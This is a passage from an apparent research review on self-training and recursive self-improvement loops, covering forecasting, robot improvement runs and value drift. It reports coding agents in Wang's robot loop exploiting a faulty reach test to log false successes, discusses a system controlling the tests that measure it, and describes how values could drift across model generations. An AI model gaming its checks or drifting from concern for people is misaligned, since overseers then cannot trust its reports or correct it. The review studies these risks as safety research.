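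The shape of the curve also rules out some outcomes in advance. A sigmoid whose limit is above its starting score can only rise, so it cannot represent a collapse. Bailey and colleagues' running total of proved statements can't fall either. The exponential model is similarly restricted because Sun and colleagues assume that both answering and judging improve. They also fit their curve to uncertainty, so a model that became more confident in wrong answers would appear to be improving, as it would under the theorem of Fu and colleagues.

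To forecast honesty, researchers would have to audit it at every checkpoint and fit a curve to the results. They could use solve rate instead only if they knew how it was related to honesty and had reason to expect that relationship to last. In the majority-voting runs, agreement and accuracy rose together for hundreds of steps before diverging.

### Does a gain survive the next update?

An update that looks harmless can still leave the model worse prepared for the next update. *Third Eye* (Dutta, Padala and colleagues, 2026) tested this with five models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. Each model attempted school mathematics or programming problems, then tried to correct its failures. Only corrections that passed an answer check or a code test could become training data.

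In each run, the researchers made three batches of two corrected problems each and trained a separate copy of the model on each batch for 50 steps. Each copy then generated its own corrections and went through a second update, which the researchers ran three times from the same point. The 64 runs gave 192 first updates and 576 second updates.

They scored each model by its average change in accuracy from the original model on three kinds of questions: the task it had trained on, different problems in the same field, and general knowledge. They used separate questions to select the best of the three first updates. The table gives all changes from the original model in percentage points.

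| Model | All updates, at first | All updates, after the second | Selected update, at first | Selected update, after the second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | −0.50 | −0.41 | −0.25 | −0.36 |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.75 | −1.55 | −0.44 | −1.12 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.87 | −3.71 | +0.28 | −3.16 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −4.20 | −7.56 | −3.42 | −5.92 |
| SmolLM3-3B | −3.65 | −8.02 | −3.41 | −7.67 |

The main comparison combined Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B. Their selected first updates looked neutral, with an average change of +0.02 points, but the second update lowered the result by 1.78 points (95% interval 0.68 to 2.88). Most of that loss came from Llama.

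Immediate gains lasted more often for Qwen3-4B than for Llama-3.2-3B. Llama-3.2-3B improved at first in nine of its 16 runs, but in seven of those nine it was below its starting point after the second update. Qwen3-4B improved at first in eight runs and stayed above its starting point in all eight.

Choosing the best update hid some of the harm, since the first update made every model worse when averaged over all three candidates. If you assume that the second update does as much damage as the first, doubling the first average predicts the second to within 1 point for four of the five models. The exception is Llama-3.2-3B, where doubling gives −1.74 and the actual figure is −3.71. This rule comes from looking at the published averages, so it would need testing on new runs. Dutta and colleagues did not fit a forecaster to these results, and they report that earlier forecasting attempts had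 shown no reliable advantage.

Answer formatting also worsened more in the second update than in the first. For Llama-3.2-3B, the share of mathematics answers with no clear final number rose from 2.3% to 4.5% and then to 10.2%. For SmolLM3-3B, it rose from 3.1% to 4.7% and then to 15.1%. Two changes are too few to establish compounding, but a straight-line forecast from the first update would have underestimated the final share for both models.

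Training for 50 steps on only two problems is extreme, because the model is trained on each correction about 200 times. Larger batches might do less damage. When Dutta and colleagues tried fewer steps or more corrections, the results were too uncertain to show whether either helped.

Predictions based on the first rounds can also be too pessimistic. In *The Frontier Must Grow* (Schröder, 2026), Qwen3-4B writes short programs and predicts what they will print, and an interpreter supplies the correct output. Each round resets the model and trains it on every program collected so far whose output it had predicted wrongly at least once in four attempts. The table shows results on two exams, averaged over four runs.

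| Exam | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 889 programs the original model had failed | 1.3% | 13.0% | 19.0% | 24.6% |
| 2,340 new programs | 8.3% | 8.7% | 13.8% | 16.7% |

The first round appears to produce the largest gain on the original exam but almost none on the new one. Schröder attributes most of the early gain to how the original exam's questions were chosen. A model that has failed nearly every question can hardly do worse, so random changes in its answers tend to raise its score. On the new exam, a straight line through the starting and round-one scores would have predicted 9.5% for round three, far below the actual 16.7%.

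In an earlier version of the experiment, four runs that differed only in their seed all improved for two rounds. In the third round, two kept improving, one answered only one more question correctly, and one got worse, so the first two rounds were not enough to predict even whether the third would bring improvement or decline.

### Four conditions for extrapolation

Extending an early trend is reasonable if the update rule and the judge stay the same, the mix of candidates is stable, and there is no threshold between the observed rounds and the predicted ones. The table compares the main experiments against these conditions.

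| Condition | Value selection | Bailey and colleagues | Dutta and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same update rule | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Same judge | Agreement shifted as the candidates changed | Yes, a proof checker and a frozen Guide | Yes, answer checks and code tests |
| Stable mix of candidates | No, spread and agreement changed | With the Guide, but not without it | Doubtful, with only two new problems per update |
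| No threshold | Unknown beyond about four rounds | None in the solve rate over 200 rounds | Unknown after two updates |

The amount of training is part of the update rule. Schröder's rounds added 300, 600 and then 1,200 programs, so the third round was a much larger intervention than the first. Even an unchanged rule does not guarantee that early rounds predict later ones. Dutta and colleagues used the same procedure for both updates, but the first was a poor predictor of the second for Llama-3.2-3B.

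A self-rewarding loop breaks the condition that the judge stays fixed, because the model being trained is also the judge. If training on risky answers also makes the model favour risk more strongly when it judges, agreement rises along with the value and the drift compounds. A forecast that holds agreement at its first-round level would predict a straight line and so underestimate the later drift.

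The mix of candidates can matter just as much. In the earlier example, a model at 0.40 that chooses only among its own answers moves to 0.50. If half of the candidates instead come from a frozen model that averages 0.20, and spread and agreement stay the same, the candidates average 0.30, selection adds 0.10, and the model stays at 0.40. A forecast made with one mix would be wrong for the other from the first round.

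Early scores can't rule out a later threshold. For example, in the continued DPO runs with planted traits, the traits barely changed at first and grew later. Evidence from ordinary training runs suggests that forecasters rarely predict such changes. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) showed language models and other forecasters the first 20% of each of 682 training runs and asked them to predict the rest. On smooth loss curves, which track the trained model's prediction error, the best forecasters cut forecasting error by about two thirds compared with assuming that the last value would persist. On noisy reward curves, which are closer to what a self-training loop produces, the best language model cut it by 43% and the best curve-fitting method in the main comparison by only 13%.

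Failures were even harder to predict. Zhao and colleagues compared 100 runs that failed with 200 healthy ones. When a failure was 2% of the planned training away, the best language models ranked the failing run as riskier than a healthy one 73% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. When it was 10% away, that fell to between 61% and 67%. Even with false alarms allowed on one in five healthy runs, only one monitor caught half of the failures, and it used the same KL measure that had defined many of them.

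A description of a planned change can help predict later results when the early part of the curve doesn't show the change's effect. Zhao and colleagues also trained small models in which a change to the code took effect only after the first 20% of training. For 36 pairs of runs, choosing whichever was ahead at that point picked the eventual winner 46% of the time. Two language models that read a description of the change picked the winner every time. However, nobody planned the shift to artificial problems in self-play without the Guide, so there was no description from which to predict it.

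## How far do short experiments speak for long-running autonomous improvement?

Short experiments are a weak guide to a system that improves itself for months, because a longer run would differ in more than the number of rounds. The system might modify the part of itself that proposes changes. Its tasks could become open-ended, its standard of judgment could shift, and people might stop restarting or repairing the loop. Because of these differences, short experiments can underestimate how capable the system will become, and they usually make it look safer than it would be.

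| What changes | Short results on capability | Short results on safety |
|---|---|---|
| The improver | Too gloomy if later improvers are better | Too reassuring if a new improver brings new kinds of drift |
| The tasks | Too gloomy if the loop ran out of tasks, too reassuring if gains don't carry over to new ones | Too reassuring, because fewer tasks have checkable answers |
| The standard of judgment | Too gloomy if the old standard was faulty, too reassuring if the new one is looser | Too reassuring if the standard loosens |
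| Human repairs | Too reassuring if progress depended on them | Too reassuring if people had been catching problems early |

### A robot that improved for 123 rounds

Few published loops have run for weeks. One that did is the robot in Chen, Zhu and Zheng's census that never completed its target task. In *What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?*, Wang (2026) gave it a simulated household chore of about fifteen steps. The robot had to move the mustard and mayonnaise from the counter to the top shelf of the fridge, clearing the shelf first if necessary. After each failure, coding agents studied the records and camera images, then rewrote the robot's skills or installed other models to help it see and plan. The tests for a proposed change included replaying the recorded failure and trying new scenes and a task the agents had never seen.

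For the first 36 rounds, the loop seemed to work. The condiments started out of view, and by round 16 the agents had given the robot a way to look for them. In round 36, a fix for finding the top shelf passed every test. A report written then would have been far too reassuring, because the problem returned as the robot's programs and camera positions changed. In the last twenty rounds, the robot always failed to find the top shelf in three of the four fridge scenes and failed at grasping in the fourth.

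Weak tests explain part of this. About two dozen of the roughly 55 accepted changes got through by replaying situations the agents had already studied. But even a real improvement may barely affect a long task. If pⱼ is the chance that step j succeeds once the robot reaches it, the chance of completing all m steps is

S = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ,

and improving only step j by Δpⱼ changes it by

ΔS = (p₁ × … × pⱼ₋₁) × Δpⱼ × (pⱼ₊₁ × … × pₘ).

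Suppose a robot's chore has fifteen steps, each of which succeeds 80% of the time. The robot then completes the chore in 3.5% of attempts, and raising the fifth step's success rate to 90% lifts that to only 4.0%. Similarly, a grasping skill in round 118 did better in repeated comparisons on unseen scenes, but the robot completed no tasks in the next five rounds.

The same arithmetic can make forecasts from a short run too pessimistic. If the success rate of each of the fifteen steps rises from 80% to 90%, the completion rate rises from 3.5% to 21%, and at 95% it reaches 46%. A team could see almost no successes for many rounds, then rapid gains, even though each step improved at a steady pace. Wang's robot never reached the period of rapid gains. More than half of its attempts at the fridge task failed at the first step and almost none got past the fourth, so the agents had little evidence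 about the later steps, and nearly all their accepted changes were to perception.

Wang's one long run had no controls, so it doesn't show how often such loops stall. *ReSkill* (2026) describes a more successful loop that tests every change by running the whole task. Its average success across ten tasks rose from 30.0% to 86.2%. The loop developed its programs on the same layouts it was scored on, so 86.2% is not an audit score. Checks on individual steps were unreliable here too. In late attempts at storing tools, 24 of the 26 failed attempts passed these checks.

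### A better improver or an easier system?

Most published loops keep their improver fixed, which can make their results too pessimistic. *Gated Recursive Self-Improvement for Robot Policies* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) started with a poor training program that trained a robot's policy to copy its own successful attempts. The policy tended to get worse over repeated rounds. The researchers then let a language model revise the program between rounds, including by switching to reinforcement learning. After six rounds, success was 4.3 points higher on one set of tasks and 3.6 points higher on another than with the fixed program. Part of this gain may come from having more candidates to choose from, because the revised version trained two per round instead of one.

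Recursive self-improvement in the full sense also requires each improver to be better at producing further improvements. In *RSIGym*, Meng, Du and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents a budget of $500 per benchmark to improve another AI system. The most successful agent, Opus 5, raised the system's score on competition mathematics from 31.67% to 97.78%. But Opus 5 did not change, and Meng and colleagues note that nobody has yet tested whether the improved systems would do better research in later cycles.

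Growing gains within one run wouldn't show that the improver is getting better, because the system it works on changes too. Chen, Zhu and Zheng give an example with two systems, A and B, that both score zero. Early in a run, the improver works on A and adds 0.1. A later version of the improver works on B and adds 0.8. The later version looks eight times as good, but B may have been easier to improve.

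| Pairing | Observed in the run? | Gain if only the system matters | Gain if only the improver matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier improver on A | Yes | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Later improver on B | Yes | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Later improver on A | No | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Earlier improver on B | No | 0.8 | 0.1 |

Both explanations fit the observed pairings perfectly. More runs of the same kind don't help distinguish them if each system is paired only with its own improver. Choosing two systems with equal scores doesn't help either, since A and B already have equal scores.

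A same-start test supplies one of the missing rows. Researchers give the earlier and later improvers identical copies of one system and the same budget, then audit what each produces. If the earlier improver adds 0.1 to A, the later one is better on that system if it adds 0.8, but not if it also adds 0.1.

Only four of the 26 studies in the census that claim a better improver ran this test at a matched budget. Most of the others made a different comparison, which usually favoured their method. Seven compared a loop whose improver could change with one whose improver was frozen. That tests whether allowing changes helps over a whole run, but it can't isolate the later improver's skill because the two loops are soon working on different systems.

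Results from same-start tests are mixed. In MetaRSI, the original improver added 4.9 points to a copy of a released system, and the updated improver added 7.2. In STOP, which improves a program that improves other programs, the later improver was better with GPT-4 but not with GPT-3.5 or Mixtral. In a test of AIDE², a system that automates AI research, an agent discovered by its loop finished at 0.780 after three runs and one designed by people finished at 0.782, also after three runs. Its developers called the result inconclusive. Even a clear win covers only one update from one starting point. To show that improvers keep getting better at improving, researchers would have to repeat the test over many rounds and find a growing advantage.

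Wang's robot shows how misleading a single run can be. Wang switched the coding agents to a newer model in round 76, and the robot completed a task for the first time in round 78, when it put an object in the sink. The timing is weak evidence that the new model deserves the credit, because the model had inherited 75 rounds of work, and most of the sink successes in later rounds were accidents in which the robot dropped the object in the right place. Raising the agents' reasoning effort had no visible effect.

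### Open-ended tasks and changing standards

A fixed set of tasks can stall a loop that would otherwise keep improving. Wang reused four starting scenes per task in a deterministic simulator. For more than a dozen rounds, the robot's attempts at the fridge and cabinet tasks were identical, so the agents had nothing new to learn from. A system that met new tasks every day would not get stuck for that reason, and a forecast based on this plateau would be too pessimistic about it.

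Progress on a fixed set of tasks can also overstate what a system has learned. The Mendel Gödel Machine (Chen, Zhu and Zheng), a loop that rewrites a coding agent, raised the agent's accuracy by 42.4 points on the 60 tasks that guided the changes, but by only 10.0 and 13.3 points on two outside benchmarks. In RRSI, which rewrites the software around a model, one version had the highest score on the development tasks, 92.8, but scored within a point of the starting software on unfamiliar tasks.

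A program or an answer key could still grade these tasks, as in 72% of the census's studies. A system that worked for months would also write plans, choose research questions and decide which risks to accept. No answer key would reveal a decline in its honesty or judgment on such work, so a clean safety record on checkable tasks is only weak evidence of safety on open-ended ones.

The standard of judgment can also change. In MASS, a system for improving teams of agents, the same model did the work, evaluated it and proposed improvements. Scores from outside model judges also showed gains, although one of those judges had written the practice tasks. Performance was flat on two benchmarks that graded answers by running code. In a longer run, the evaluator might change from round to round, and later scores could rise because the standard had loosened.

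Changing the standard can also get a loop improving again. At first, Wang's evaluator didn't detect when the condiments were out of view, so the agents kept trying to choose better among the objects the robot could see. Once people corrected the evaluator, the agents worked out that the robot needed to search. A short experiment with the faulty evaluator would have made the agents look less capable than they were. But the correction came from outside the loop, where people could compare the evaluator's report with what was happening in the simulator.

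### When nobody repairs the loop

Wang allowed people to repair the testing software but not to write skills for the robot. They made 113 repairs, about twice the number of changes the loop accepted. One fault was the test that treated the arm's reach as a sphere, which the agents had learned to exploit. Hundreds of recorded successes lay within a millimetre of the sphere's surface, and the grasps that followed failed because the arm could not reach.

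The loop's memory was also faulty. When the agents asked for a new kind of model, the software sometimes recorded the request as a failed attempt, although nobody had tried the idea. The agents then read those records and declined to work on the problem again.

People also supplied an idea the agents had missed. To find the top shelf, the agents kept adding geometric rules until one skill had 33 adjustable thresholds in about three thousand lines of code. Wang found that a small model trained on images and text identified the shelf in all four pictures tried. The agents looked for such models only after a person suggested it, and the robot never used the ones they installed.

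Without the repairs, the loop would probably have stalled sooner, so even this disappointing run may overstate what the agents could do alone. But the agents were the first to diagnose several of the faults that people repaired. A system with permission to fix its own testing software might have got further, though it would also control the tests used to measure its improvement.

Short experiments also rely on people, though less visibly. Researchers choose the settings, restart failed runs and decide when to stop. Software can take over some of this work. In the loop of Wang, Wang and colleagues, a gate keeps a new policy only if it does at least as well as its parent on 200 new trials. After six rounds with the poor training program, the gated loop was 15.5 points ahead of an ungated one on one set of tasks and 8.4 points ahead on another. In the most extreme case, accepting every update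 cut the success rate from 58.5% to 7%. The average gaps are much smaller, so that collapse was probably not typical of six rounds.

With a good training program, a looser gate that accepted losses of up to 5 points did at least as well over twelve rounds as the strict one. It did not cause the slow decline that earlier simulations of medical software suggested could follow from tolerating small losses. But the looser gate also rejected any policy more than 5 points below the original, which limited the total loss. Both gates measured only whether the robot completed its task, so a gate of this kind can replace a person who rejects failed updates, but not one who notices that the test is wrong.

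### Where the worry about values comes from

The worry that values might drift over repeated self-training is older than most of these experiments. *Supervising AIs Improving AIs*, an agenda Pope wrote up when GPT-4 was new, lists it among the problems to solve before AI systems collect their own data and train on it for many rounds. Pope thought changes to training data were riskier than changes to algorithms, because a model gets most of its behaviour from its data, while a new algorithm rarely makes one set of values more likely than another.

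The planted-trait experiments of Roe and colleagues complicate that distinction. Traits grew under continued DPO but almost never under ordinary fine-tuning, so the training method can determine whether a value drifts, even if it doesn't favour any particular value.

Pope's main example is a model that filters the training data for its successor. Suppose the model is slightly biased against some group of people and removes texts it considers implausible. It will remove too many favourable texts about the group and too few hostile ones. The next model learns from what is left, becomes more biased, and filters the data again. Any mild preference could grow this way, including a political opinion or a taste for one style of writing.

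A short run would reveal little of this. Suppose, for example, that favourable and hostile texts are equally common at first, and each generation removes 3% of the favourable ones and 1% of the hostile ones. Hostile texts then make up 51.5% of the total after three generations, 55.1% after ten and 64.8% after thirty. This assumes that the filter's bias stays the same. If the bias grew as the data became more hostile, as Pope expects, the later figures would be higher.

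Pope also worried that words could gradually lose their usual meaning for the model. For example, when reinforcement learning rewards only correct final answers, a model's written reasoning may contain more mistakes even as its answers improve. It would then be harder for people to understand why the model did something and to correct it.

Some traits may also be easier to lose than others. Skill at building tools or acquiring resources is useful for almost any goal, so if one generation lost it, training would tend to restore it in the next. Training would not tend to restore concern for people unless something outside the system kept rewarding it. If each generation had a 1% chance of permanently losing that concern, the chance of losing it would be about 3% after three generations and 26% after thirty.

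### Resets, outside tests and human choice

In practice, AI developers don't leave a loop alone for thirty generations. They often train a new model from fresh weights, test it on material from outside the loop, and decide whether to release it. Each of these steps interrupts the process Pope describes, but none stops it completely.

Resetting the weights stops drift that builds up in them, and it removed most of the growth in the planted-trait experiments. To stop drift that passes through the data, a laboratory would have to reset the data too. In the filtering example, training every generation from fresh weights would change nothing, because each one would still inherit a corpus that its predecessors had filtered. Going back to the original texts every time would keep the share of hostile texts at 50.5% in every generation, as long as the filter itself got no worse.

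Outside tests can detect drift only in what they measure, and only if developers compare new models with old ones. A shift of half a point per generation would be very hard to notice between consecutive models. Pope also distinguishes between satisfying people in a single conversation and continuing to do so after many rounds of learning. Most tests of a finished model measure only the first.

Human choice is the strongest part of the reply because it can supply outside pressure in favor of concern for people, which would otherwise have none. When developers reject callous or dishonest models, they select against those traits in every generation. But people can also select for drift without realizing it, for example by preferring models that flatter them. Human choice also protects less as people make fewer of the decisions, so it matters how much of AI development they still direct.

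### What Google DeepMind reports

In October 2026, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". It also found that AI was automating some parts of the work while humans remained involved.

The laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a different impression the following month. In an interview on 29 November, he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, adds that AI systems now help researchers design models, tune settings, generate training data and find faults in their successors. Kavukcuoglu said that humans would continue to oversee the loop, and did not say that it runs by itself.

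These accounts could both be true, because AI could do a large share of the work while overall progress stays at its old pace, for instance if each new gain is harder to achieve. The October report also assessed Argon, the first of four Gemini 4 models that Google released between 13 October and 18 November, while Kavukcuoglu was speaking about the whole series. But a quick series of releases is weak evidence that newer models are better at improving AI, because the models may share much of the same work. Researchers would learn more from a same-start test, which gives an older and a newer Gemini model the same research project and budget and compares the results.

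How much to worry about values depends partly on where people remain involved, and especially on who checks the training data that the models now help generate. If people approve every code change but rarely examine the data, drift in values could pass through the data from one generation of models to the next.

Toner, Beers and colleagues report in *When AI Builds AI* that some outside observers see the growing use of AI in research as a sign that full automation is coming, while others see it as an ordinary extension of existing software tools. As long as people choose the data, repair the tests and approve each model, development at a laboratory is more like a series of short, supervised experiments than an autonomous loop. Short experiments are then a reasonable guide to individual stages of the work, but they don't show the drift that can build up between stages.
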